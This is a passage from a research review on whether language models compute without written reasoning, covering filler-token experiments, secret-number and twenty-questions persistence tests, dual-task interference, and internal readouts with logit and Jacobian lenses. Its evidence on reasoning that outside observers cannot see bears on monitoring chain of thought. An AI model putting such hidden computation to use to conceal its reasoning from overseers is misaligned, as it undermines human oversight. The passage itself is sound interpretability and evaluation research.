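Part of the difference from Balesni and colleagues' 20% must come from the models, since Gemini 3 Pro is far more capable than Llama 3 8B. But Greenblatt's questions also used facts from the model's original training, and some of the combinations may have been in the training text too. The lower score on three-step questions doesn't show how much the model had memorised, because longer chains have more steps that can fail and are also less likely to appear in any text.

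Problems built from random values avoid this uncertainty because the model can't have memorised the answers. In one of Brauer and colleagues' tasks, the prompt defines variables with nonsense names, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and then asks for 3da − 79. The model has to work out that da is 81 before it can reach 164. The prompt also defines irrelevant variables, so the model has to follow the right names. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of these problems immediately.

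### Answering through the choice of language

Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, tested whether models can solve problems without written steps by having them give the answer through the language of their reply. A typical prompt tells the model to respond in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5 and in English if it is less, then gives it an unrelated task, such as explaining photosynthesis. The model has to choose a language before it writes the first word, so it can't work out the comparison in writing.

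The benchmark has 250 problems in each of eight categories, including arithmetic, causal, moral and spatial reasoning. Each problem appears twice, with the order of its two conditions swapped, which makes 4,000 items. The correct language is always one of eight languages other than English. Hagendorff and Fabi limited replies to ten tokens and left out reasoning models, which might have worked out the answer in hidden text.

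Of the 18 models tested, GPT-4.5 did best with about 75%, followed by Grok-2 with 67% and the largest Llama 3.1 with 66%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22% and Llama 4 Scout 12%. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

A model could score well by switching languages whenever a prompt mentions another language. To check for this, Hagendorff and Fabi ran 800 reversed items, in which English was correct, and the models averaged 86.5%. This counts against constant switching, but a model that always replied in English would score 100% on these items without solving anything, so the two versions are informative only together. A model that ignored the problem and replied in English 86.5% of the time would score 86.5% on the reversed items and 13.5% on the original ones, which required switching. Llama 4 Scout's 12% on the original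 items could therefore reflect no reasoning. GPT-4.5's 75% is far too high for this explanation unless it did unusually badly on the reversed items.

Hagendorff and Fabi also tested models on addition problems with increasingly large numbers. Each prompt asked the model to respond in English if a sum equalled a stated result and in another language otherwise. The stated result was always wrong, so the other language was always correct. The error was usually about 20%, large enough to spot with a rough estimate. GPT-4o mini averaged 86% on these problems, compared with 40% on the main benchmark, and its accuracy fell by only about ten percentage points as the numbers grew. Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that it was using a rule of thumb, but say they can't reliably tell when a model does this.

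### Why meaningless tokens might help

A model that answers immediately has few positions between the question and the answer at which to compute. Filler tokens, such as dots or a count from 1 to 100, add more. The filler is the same for every question, so it can't contain a hint about the answer. If accuracy still rises, the model may be using the extra positions for hidden computation.

The dots add computation that can only run in parallel. In a model with 60 layers, a chain of dependent operations can span at most 60 layers, whether the prompt contains ten dots or a thousand. The result at the top layer of one dot can't feed into the bottom layer at the next, because the next token is already fixed. A chain of thought avoids this limit because the model chooses each token based on what it has just computed.

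Pfau and colleagues describe this in terms of TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their size grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in this class. Adding a polynomial number of filler tokens makes the corresponding circuit larger but no deeper, and its size remains polynomial in the input length. Filler therefore can't let a transformer solve problems outside TC⁰, though it may let the transformer solve more of the problems within it.

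Pfau and colleagues use a problem called 3SUM, in which the model must determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because their first digits sum to 10 and so do their second digits. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 possible triples. With filler dots, the model can check them using many positions but few layers. Each dot can add up one of the 66 pairs, the next layer can check whether a third number completes the pair, and the answer position can check whether any pair had a match.

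More generally, suppose a problem has the form "is there an x, a y, and so on, such that…", with k variables that each range over n items. Filler of length n^k is then enough to give each combination its own position.

A small Llama-style model with 34 million parameters learned to solve 3SUM perfectly with filler dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. The advantage grew with the length of the list, up to 12 numbers. But the model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written solutions that divided the problem into independent pairs. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning, didn't teach it to do so.

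*Thinking Without Words* (2026) cites later theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal and by London and Kanade, which also suggests that such tokens extend what a transformer can compute. These results describe what is possible and don't show whether an ordinary model has learned to do it.

### From no effect to clear gains

Pfau and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Lanham and colleagues and by Sachan, in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored no higher on common question-answering and mathematics tests with filler before the answer than when they answered immediately. Pfau and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler but that larger ones might.

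In December 2025, Greenblatt reported that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on mathematics problems from about 45% to 51%, with no special training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, then tested 13 models on multiplying two four-digit numbers and on calculations with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt included ten solved examples in the same format. When a count from 1 to 100 came before the answer, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on the nested calculations.

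Other models benefited less consistently. The researchers could reliably prevent written reasoning in ten of the 13 models. Six of these gained 3 to 10 points on multiplication, but only Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash clearly gained on the nested calculations.

Brauer and colleagues found gains in two open-weights models on all the tasks they tried. The table shows accuracy without filler and with it.

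| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One recalled fact plus a given number | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a capital or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations (easier version for Kimi K2) | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on atomic numbers by three points, but it also made many correct answers wrong. Brauer and colleagues report that, in one condition, filler changed 135 of 1,500 answers (9%) from wrong to right. Their p-value of about 0.0005 on McNemar's test implies that about 85 others went from right to wrong.

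The gain on systems of equations is more surprising, because each step depends on the one before and filler adds no layers. The problems evidently fit within the model's depth, since it solved 31% of them without filler. The added positions may let the model attempt a step several times, or store values in separate vectors instead of crowding them into one. We can't tell which of these happens from the accuracy figures alone.

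Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* also covers prompts that repeat the problem. Like filler, a repeat adds positions, but its text is meaningful. When the model first reads "the last letter of the name of the capital of Haryana", it processes "last letter" before it reaches the name of the place. In a second copy, it can process those words with the whole question available. A gain from repeats could come from this second reading, from the additional positions or from both. Pfau and colleagues built a task around the same difficulty. A final token revealed how the preceding numbers had been scrambled, and their small model reached 94% accuracy when the input appeared twice.

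### Could the format explain the gains?

Filler also makes the prompt longer and perhaps more like one that precedes a careful answer, and it adds instructions that mention the filler. Any of these changes could improve the answers even if the model does no hidden work on the problem.

Baherwani and colleagues tested several of these possibilities on Opus 4.5, using the repeated word "pause" as filler.

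| Condition | Multiplication | Nested calculations |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Filler after the question | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| The same, but the instructions don't mention filler | 80.8% | 51.7% |
| Filler before the question | 73.4% | 44.2% |
| The model writes the filler itself | 82.0% | 53.5% |

Removing the mention of filler made almost no difference, so the model wasn't just responding to that instruction. The most useful control puts the filler before the question. The prompt keeps the same words and length, but the model can't use the filler to work on the problem, because the vectors at those tokens can't contain anything about a question that comes later. With this control, the gain almost disappeared on both tasks. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain when they put the filler first.

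This control doesn't rule out every effect of format. Filler after the question also separates the question from the answer, as written reasoning would, and that separation alone might improve the model's answers.

Filler text can raise a model's accuracy even when the model can't work on the question at the filler tokens. Baherwani and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-235B do multiplication without solved examples, and adding a count as filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from receiving any information from the earlier text, so that no work on the question could happen there, accuracy was still 60.7%. Nearly all of the gain in this setting therefore came from something else, such as a change in position or in how the model distributed its attention. An outside observer would have seen the rise in accuracy but could not have run the blocking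 test, which requires internal access.

The choice of filler can also matter more than we would expect from the theory. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of multiplications right without filler, but close to 0% after lists of animals or fruits, because it wrote long replies instead of using the short answer format. For Qwen3-235B, the types of filler that hurt performance most without solved examples helped most with five or ten. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, dots, counts and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled counts and alphabets did worse.

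Gains from filler on easier tests may come more from format than from hidden work. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on two multiple-choice tests, with smaller models benefiting most and from almost any kind of filler token. If filler mainly gave models room for difficult hidden work, we might expect larger models to make better use of it. The study instead suggests that small models have more to gain because they more often lack the capacity for the task. Without a condition that puts filler before the question, we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the gains come from hidden work or from format.

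### Preventing written reasoning

All these tests depend on the model answering immediately, and telling it to do so doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues told two versions of a small Qwen model not to reason. The version trained to follow instructions averaged about 24 reasoning tokens, but the version trained to reason still averaged about 575.

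A more reliable method is to supply the start of the reply, up to and including "Answer:", so that the model continues directly with the answer. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to write a count before answering the nested calculations, 61% of its replies contained reasoning. After they discarded these, 67% of the remaining replies were right. When they supplied the start of the reply instead, almost no replies contained reasoning, and accuracy was 57% to 58%. The model had tended to reason on the harder problems, so discarding those replies left an easier set.

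Counting all the discarded replies as wrong avoids overstating the model's ability, but here it would give an accuracy of 26%, less than half the properly measured figure. An observer who can't supply the start of the answer should at least compare the two versions of the prompt on the problems where neither reply contained reasoning.

Some major services no longer let users supply the start of a model's reply, so Baherwani and colleagues couldn't do this for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. For Opus 4.6, they report that accuracy on the nested calculations rose from 61.7% to 91.7% with filler, the largest rise in the study. But about 90% of its replies to the filler prompt contained reasoning, so the higher figure is based on only about a tenth of the 1,000 problems, probably the easier ones, and is not good evidence that filler helped.

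GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on the nested calculations without filler, while GPT-5.2 scored 23.2%. The small margin of error suggests that the researchers kept nearly all of GPT-5.5's replies, so discarding the hard problems can't explain its score. GPT-5.5 may be able to do these calculations without written steps, or it may have reasoned in text that the service didn't return, even though the researchers had switched reasoning off. Checking the reported number of reasoning tokens would help tell these explanations apart, if the service counts them accurately.

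Open-weights models don't have this limitation. Kimi K2.5, for example, is trained to reason, but Brauer and colleagues stopped it from doing so by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of its reply. Filler still raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on sums of atomic numbers and from 31% to 46% on systems of equations.

### Reading the intermediate values at the dots

Brauer and colleagues also looked for the intermediate results inside DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They used the logit lens, which converts a vector from a middle layer into token scores as though the vector came from the last layer. This shows which words or numbers already score highest at that layer.

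When DeepSeek V3 correctly added two atomic numbers with ten dots as filler, the first number was most visible at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. The attention weights are consistent with this. Without filler, up to 15.8% of the attention from the answer position went to the question. With filler, this fell to 3–4% at the same layer, while 13–18% went to the filler positions, which in turn attended to the question.

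To find out whether someone could recover the values without knowing them in advance, the researchers built a four-step procedure:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers.
2. Subtract each token's average over all questions, to remove tokens that the model favours regardless of the question.
3. Add up what remains for each token and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
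4. Give these to another language model, which sees neither the question nor the answer, and ask what the first model was working on.

With the second model's top two guesses counted, the better of two judges identified the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of correctly answered questions, depending on the task and model. Without a judge, the values were the top two candidates in 35% to 85% of cases.

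The figures that rely on a judge need some caution. For DeepSeek V3's sums of atomic numbers, the judge found both numbers 82% of the time. When the researchers replaced the two true numbers in its list with random ones, it still named the true ones 39% of the time, because the list also contained element names from which it could work out the atomic numbers. The question had already named those elements, so finding their names at the dots doesn't show that the model had recalled anything about them. The system of equations avoids this problem because its variable names are nonsense. In that task, the hidden value was among the top two candidates in 82% of cases without a judge, and adding a judge barely improved that figure.

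A value that researchers can read isn't necessarily one that the model uses. As the first section described, copying the stored states at the dots from a source question to another question moved the answer towards that of the source question. Brauer and colleagues repeated this for sums of atomic numbers, using pairs of questions that shared the second element but not the first. With 50 dots, copying the states at all 53 filler positions raised the source question's answer by 70 places in the model's ranking. Copying only the 12 positions where the researchers could read the first atomic number raised it by 65 places, while copying the other 41 raised it by 12. The model therefore drew on the first number mainly at those 12 positions.

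These results confirm the behavioural argument for tasks with a single, nameable intermediate value, in two open-weight models. Researchers can't run the procedure on a closed model without its owner's cooperation, and it would miss any computation that doesn't correspond to particular tokens.

When DeepSeek V3 got a sum of atomic numbers wrong, both numbers were usually readable at the dots, but their sum was not. In those cases, the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them. Accuracy scores can't show this, because a model that had never recalled the numbers could have given the same wrong answer.

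## Testing what a model holds or computes during another task

A model asked for the last letter of the capital of Haryana can work out the capital when it needs the letter. To hold a result, it would have to settle on it at one point and use it much later, without writing it in between. A model might also work on one problem while writing about another. The simplest case to test is a choice that the model claims to have made but hasn't written down.

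### A secret number

Suppose someone asks a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, and the model replies that it has one. The observer makes ten copies of the conversation and asks about a different number in each. If the model holds a single number x and answers honestly, it says yes to number i only when x is i. The ten probabilities of a "yes" must then add up to 1:

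P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(x = 1) + … + P(x = 10) = 1

This is true no matter how strongly the model prefers some numbers. A model that picks 7 in 60% of conversations, 3 in 30% and 8 in 10% has a total of 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. A model that holds no number might answer according to how likely a guess is to be right. Each guess has a one in ten chance of being right, so the model would nearly always answer "no", and its total would be close to 0.

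Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran this test on 17 models and asked about each number 200 times.

| Model | Sum of the ten "yes" rates |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| The other 11 models | 0.045 or less |

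One of the 11, o1-mini, has a reported total of −0.005, which must be a mistake because a rate can't be negative. Two other versions of GPT-4o scored exactly 0.

Even a model that passed perfectly would get a total slightly off 1 in a sample of this size. If it picked every number equally often, the standard error of the total would be about 0.07. By that standard, the totals for the August version of GPT-4o and the smallest Llama are consistent with 1, the largest Llama's total is nearly three standard errors too high, and the rest are far too low.

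But a total near 1 is weak evidence that a model holds a number, because a model that said yes at random 10% of the time would also pass. Huang and colleagues tested the August version of GPT-4o on other ranges, and its total was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3, 2.03 for 1 to 9 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. It accepted most guesses when there were three numbers and rejected nearly all of them when there were twenty, so its good result with ten numbers looks like a coincidence.

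The distribution of "yes" answers across the numbers is more informative than their total. The request and the acknowledgement ("Got it!") are identical in every copy, and a model computes its stored states from that text without any random step. If those states contained a chosen number before the question arrived, it should be the same number in every copy, and nearly all the "yes" answers should go to it. GPT-4o answered "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of runs, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%, which looks more like graded guesses than one stored number.

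The argument isn't conclusive, because the copies may not have been identical. Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 should raise the odds of the less likely answer to the tenth power, cutting the rate of 6 from 20% to about one in a million. The rate fell only to 8.5%, so something must have varied between requests, perhaps the servers or the exact text.

Temperature can also produce a false pass. Given GPT-4o's rates, a program that always picked the likelier answer would output "yes" for 7 and "no" for the other nine numbers. The total would be exactly 1, as the test requires, even though the model may not have held any number.

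### What a failure means

Huang and colleagues conclude that current models don't hold hidden states, and they attribute this to the models' architecture. Their results support only the narrower claim that, in most of these models, the answers weren't truthful reports of a single held number. A model that always answers "no" may hold no number, may hold one and answer falsely, or may hold one in a form that doesn't affect its answers to yes-or-no questions.

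The architecture doesn't rule out holding a number either. A model's stored states carry results from earlier tokens to later ones, and Brauer and colleagues changed DeepSeek V3's answers by copying the states at a row of dots. A likelier explanation, also mentioned by Huang and colleagues, is that training does little to reward settling on a number the model hasn't been asked to write. All 17 models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the totals may not describe current models.

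Models that write a chain of thought could write the number there. This design supplies a prewritten acknowledgement, so they cannot do this before the first guess. Even when a model writes the number in its reasoning, the service may remove that reasoning before the next turn.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) studies the same problem using a secret word and argues that programs built on language models need a private working memory. It includes a passage of reasoning in which a model writes that it may pick a word internally but "that thought isn't persisted". The passage describes the problem well, but it is little better as evidence than any other account a model gives of itself.

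### Twenty questions

In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a similar argument about twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A model can play the first role, answering "no" to "Is it alive?" and "yes" to "Is it smaller than a car?", without having chosen an object. Suppose the player gives up and the model names a toaster. If someone samples that reply again, the model may name a kettle, which fits the earlier answers just as well. On their account, the model starts with a range of possible objects rather than a single one, and each answer narrows the range.

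If a model names different objects in different continuations, that is good evidence against a single held object, because every continuation starts from the same stored states. But how often each object appears also matters. If the model names a toaster in 19 of 20 continuations and a kettle in the other, it may well hold a toaster, and random sampling may have produced the kettle.

Consistent answers at the end of a game are much weaker evidence that the model held one object from the start, because after fifteen questions only one familiar object may fit. It helps to ask for the object at several points, each time in a fresh copy of the game so far. A model that held a toaster from the start would name it after one question and after fifteen. If the copies named a dozen different objects after one question but only toasters after fifteen, the answers given in between must have narrowed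 the choice.

In Huang and colleagues' version of this game, they asked the model up to 250 questions comparing the secret object's size, weight, length, density or hardness with other things. A model failed once no object on their list of 60 fitted all its answers. GPT-4o mini failed all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o completed 13.5% of its games without failing.

They read these contradictions as a failure to hold an object, but in one of their own checks, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 79% of games when the prompt named the object at every step. It did so in 72.5% when the prompt also gave the correct rankings. The model didn't need to hold anything in these versions, so most of the contradictions must have another cause, such as errors in a long series of comparisons.

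Another of their tests adapts a magician's number trick. The model "thinks of" four numbers, repeats the sequence, then follows instructions to move and discard numbers, setting one aside early on. If the model follows the instructions correctly, the last number left equals the one set aside, so the observer can check whether the two match without knowing the original four. Without written reasoning, they matched in at most 26% of 150 runs, and in under 6% for most models. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought, got a match every time.

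A model can produce a match without tracking anything, by giving the number it produces most often both times. About two-thirds of o1-mini's matches involved a 7. A mismatch is also ambiguous, because the model may hold four numbers but make a mistake while rearranging them. An observer could test for this by writing the four numbers in the prompt and still forbidding written reasoning. If the model fails that version too, the rearranging is the problem.

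### Two tasks at once

Psychologists can also detect mental work by checking whether it worsens performance on another task done at the same time. For example, people tend to do worse at mental arithmetic while silently repeating a phone number, so their errors are evidence of the repetition. This effect is called dual-task interference. The usual explanation is that both tasks draw on the same limited capacity.

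*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) describes a standard human test of this kind, which Turner and Engle introduced in 1989. People judge whether a sum such as "(3 × 4) + 11 = 20" is right, then memorise a word. After two to six rounds, they try to recall the words in order. The sums make it hard to spend the whole time rehearsing the words.

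Measuring interference requires testing each task alone and both together, and scoring both tasks each time. People can maintain their performance on one task at the expense of the other, so an unchanged score on the main task may mean only that they neglected the second task.

It is less clear what two tasks would compete for in a language model. Every token gets the same amount of processing, so a second task can't slow the model down the way it slows a person. The tasks might compete for layers if both need many dependent steps in one pass, or for space in the vector at one position. But the model could do the two calculations at different positions, or in different parts of the same vector, without interference. A lack of interference is therefore weak evidence that no second process was running.

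### Adding a second task to a prompt

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on CogLoadBench, a set of problems that keeps the main question fixed and changes what surrounds it. Some versions add one of three tasks at the top of the prompt:

- Memory: silently remember "TIGER, RED, JULY" and write the words out at the end.
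- Counting: count how often "the" appears in the text.
- Arithmetic: work out 34 × 26 without showing the calculation.

The main problems are math word problems, chains of statements in which one thing turns into another, and analogies with a hidden rule for changing short codes. Each condition used 200 problems per model, and the table gives accuracy averaged over the five models.

| Main problem | No second task | Memory | Counting | Arithmetic |
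|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Chains of statements | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Average mathematics accuracy was unchanged with the memory task, but it fell by 1 to 6 points in four models and rose by 14.5 points in Llama 3.1 8B, from 58.5% to 73%. The arithmetic task also raised that model's score, by 11.5 points. Competition for capacity can't make a model better at its main task, so the additional instructions must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model laid out its answer. Extra instructions can presumably also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to capacity.

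The arithmetic task lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on analogies and 2.9 on chains of statements. In log-odds, however, average accuracy fell more on chains (about 0.74) than on analogies (about 0.26). The drop in percentage points is larger for analogies partly because their accuracy starts near 50%, where a given change in log-odds changes the percentage most.

These prompts also differ from a human memory test because the three words stay in the prompt, and the model can reread them when it has to write them out. It doesn't need to hold them while it solves the main problem, so the memory task may place no load on it. Gupta and colleagues also scored only the answer to the main problem, so their accuracy figures don't show whether the models counted correctly, or at all.

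### Shared capacity or a different prompt?

Longer prompts probably explain little of the drop in accuracy. Each added task lengthens the prompt by only a few sentences. When Gupta and colleagues doubled the number of mathematical problems in the prompt from 10 to 20, accuracy on the target problem fell from 87.8% to 86.8%, while the counting task lowered it by about six points.

Writing out the second result is also unlikely to have lowered accuracy on the main problem, because the instructions tell the model to write it after the main answer. But the prompts also ask for a brief explanation before the answer. A model might use part of that explanation for the second task, or shorten it, and so lose accuracy on the main problem. Comparing the explanations across conditions would show whether this happened.

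Conflicting instructions are harder to rule out. Under the standard prompt, the model must answer only the final question and give its output in two fields. The second task requires another answer and a third field. The model may do worse because it has to reconcile these instructions, even if it never starts counting.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a general sign of load in the models' internal activity. They trained a small classifier on features such as the size and spread of that activity. It recognised prompts with a second task almost perfectly after training on examples of them, but did no better than chance after training only on other kinds of load, such as more distractors or shuffled statements. These features therefore give no evidence of a common state of overload.

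An observer without internal access can still separate some of these explanations by changing one part of the second task at a time:

| Change to the arithmetic task | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Keep the text but tell the model to ignore it | Whether the text alone lowers accuracy |
| Supply the product, 884, and ask the model to copy it at the end | Whether the extra field and instructions lower accuracy without any calculation |
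| Replace 34 × 26 with an easier product of the same length | Whether the loss depends on difficulty |
| Score the product as well as the main answer | Whether the model did the second task |

The clearest sign that the tasks share capacity would be a drop in performance that appears only when the model has to calculate and grows as the calculation gets harder. The model might still have done the calculation in its written explanation, so the observer should also run the test with the model answering immediately.

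### Sentences mixed with sums

Emura and Sugawara included the first of these controls. They interleaved sentences with sums, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and asked yes-or-no questions about who did what. In one condition the model ignored the sums, and in another it solved them before answering the question. A third condition used the sentence without a sum.

People under heavy mental load are more likely to misread a sentence with an implausible meaning, for example by reading "The cocktail blended the bartender" as though the bartender had done the blending. If a second task loads a model in a similar way, it should lower the model's accuracy more on implausible sentences than on plausible ones.

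For most sentence types, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini showed a larger gap in performance between plausible and implausible sentences when they had to solve the sums than when they had to ignore them, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% throughout. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 generally did worse on implausible sentences whether or not they solved the sums, so interrupting the sentence seems to have been enough to cause the difference in these four models.

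A model that leans towards "no" under load could also produce a larger gap. It would wrongly answer "no" when asked whether the cocktail blended the bartender, even if it had read the sentence correctly. Emura and Sugawara therefore analysed questions whose correct answer was "yes" separately from those whose correct answer was "no". GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini showed the larger gap in both groups, so a preference for "no" can't explain their results.

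Extra output could still explain the difference. Models that did the sums wrote the results before answering the question, while models that ignored the sums didn't. A further condition could supply those results in the prompt, so that the same numbers appear between the sentence and the answer without the model calculating them. The experiment also has the model do the tasks one after the other, at least in its visible output. o3-mini and o4-mini also write hidden reasoning, in which they could have restored the sentence before answering.

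Emura and Sugawara ran a small version of the experiment with people. Of 33 participants, 14 met the criteria for analysis. The gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 points with the sentence alone, 3.5 when participants ignored the sums and 6.4 when they solved them. The direction matches GPT-4o's, but the sample was too small for statistical tests.

### When did the model compute the answer?

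A model that correctly answers 34 × 26 at the end of a CogLoadBench prompt may have computed 884 while solving the main problem, or it may have started only when it reached the field for the product. The correct answer alone can't distinguish between the two.

A model can compute several steps on demand, in one pass immediately before it answers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and looked for the intermediate results at the last position. The first, 21, became the most prominent about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, came in the last layers. A correct answer to a problem of this size is therefore no reason to assume that the model started earlier.

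An observer can partly control when a model works on a question by placing the question before or after the relevant passage. If the question comes last, the model may prepare results that are useful for many questions while reading, but it can't start on this one. If the question comes first, the model can work on it while reading the passage. Higher accuracy with the question first therefore suggests that the model did useful work while reading.

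But moving the question also changes its distance from the answer and how closely the prompt resembles training text. A better comparison puts the real question at the end of both versions, then adds the same question at the beginning of one and an unrelated question of similar length at the beginning of the other. This keeps the ending identical, but only one version repeats the real question, and repetition might help by itself.

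Even a clean gain would not show what the model did earlier. It may have found the answer while reading, or only marked the relevant sentences and put them together at the end. If the order makes no difference, the observer learns even less, because the model may have worked in the background even if it could have answered on demand without doing so.

For a stronger test, the observer can pick problems that the model usually gets wrong when it answers immediately. In one version, the model sees the problem, copies 100 words of unrelated text, and then answers. In the other, it copies the text before it sees the problem. If accuracy is 50% in the first version and 30% in the second, work on the problem during the copying would explain the difference. This is a filler-token test with copied text as the filler, so the gain could also come from the format.

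### Reading a silent calculation

Researchers with internal access can look for a computation's result while the model is still doing the other task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to focus on evaluating 3² − 2 while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The model's visible output was just the sentence. They examined the model's vector at the letters "ook" in "crookedly". The most prominent words were "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers, the vector switched to predicting "edly", the rest of the word.

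They used a method called the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that works better in earlier layers. It first measures how small changes in a layer's vector affect the final vectors:

J_k = average of ∂r(t′, K) / ∂r(t, k)

Here r(t, k) is the vector at position t after layer k, and K is the last layer. The average is over positions t, positions t′ at or after t, and 1,000 texts. Multiplying a vector by J_k and converting the result into token scores shows which words the vector tends to make the model write, immediately or later. Averaging matters because the aim is to find words the model is ready to use, even if it doesn't use them in the text being examined.

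The nine and the seven are good evidence of background processing. They appeared while the model was writing something else, in the order that the calculation requires, so the model can't have waited for a later question to start calculating. But the experiment doesn't establish that the model would have used this seven if asked for the result afterwards. It might have recalculated it from the expression in the prompt.

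The instruction to focus may also have contributed less than it seems. A larger set of trials compared it with prompts that merely mentioned the target. For calculations and for concepts such as fruits, the target appeared on most trials after a mention alone, and the instruction to focus added only a little. Without a mention, the target almost never appeared. Telling the model not to think about the target left the target about as prominent as merely mentioning it did. Telling the model that the target was irrelevant reduced its prominence much more, but did not always eliminate it. An observer who wants a model to disregard part of a prompt should probably tell it that the part is irrelevant.

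The question in the prompt also changes what the model represents while reading. The researchers put one of two questions before the same passage, asking for either the next word or a property of the text, such as its tense. The model's next word had the right tense either way, but the word "past" was prominent inside the model only when the question was about when the events took place. Moving or changing a question can therefore alter the processing that an observer wants to measure.

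### Held information that a task doesn't use

A result may be present inside a model during a task without affecting that task. Across the eight passages in the experiment with Spanish text, the name of the language was about as prominent inside Claude when it continued the text as when it had to state the language. But Claude still continued in Spanish after the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". It also detected the switch when they put a French sentence into a Spanish passage, with or without the replacement.

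They found a different pattern with line lengths. The model received a text with line breaks at a regular width and either continued it, gave the number of characters in a line, or gave the first letter of that number. When it continued the text, it broke lines in about the right place, but no numbers were prominent. When it had to state the length, it answered 46, and numbers were prominent at 20 positions in the prompt. When it had to give the first letter, "F" for "forty-six", numbers were prominent at even more positions, although it never wrote a number.

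The researchers then replaced the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The stated length changed to 65 and the letter to "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. The model must have used some measure of length for all three tasks, but it made this available as a number only when the task called for one. A correct later answer about line length therefore wouldn't show that the model had held that number while writing.

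### How much fits at once

The study relates these findings to global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness developed in part by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain share a workspace of limited capacity. Information competes for a place there, and whatever gets in becomes available to all the processes. If a language model had a similar workspace, two tasks that both needed it would interfere with each other.

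The researchers estimate that about 25 of the lens's word patterns are active at a typical position in the middle layers. Together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's vectors, so most internal activity lies outside them. Several patterns can belong to one idea, so 25 is a poor estimate of the number of separate thoughts.

In one experiment, a model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were prominent at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list became prominent after the first few words, including words the model hadn't reached yet. The model evidently represented the category rather than 80 separate items. When the list switched from animals to colours, most of the animals stopped being prominent within a few words.

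The researchers also gave the model two internal tasks at once while it was copying. It could represent two concepts at the same time, even at a single token, but it had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem internally while also representing another concept. This is the most direct sign of a shared limit in these experiments, although the researchers say it is unclear whether this competition resembles the sharp competition the theory describes in the brain.

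For any dual-task test, it matters which tasks depend on this limited part of the model. When the researchers removed the ten most active patterns at each position across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The removal barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, or finding an answer in a passage. Performance on math problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly.

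Copying a sentence probably doesn't depend much on these patterns, so an observer who measured only how accurately Claude copied the line about the painting would be unlikely to notice the calculation. Interference would be much more likely to appear if Claude had to solve two multi-step problems at once without writing out its reasoning for either. The observer would still need the controls for wording, extra output and conflicting instructions to attribute a drop in performance to shared capacity.

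## What outputs cannot show

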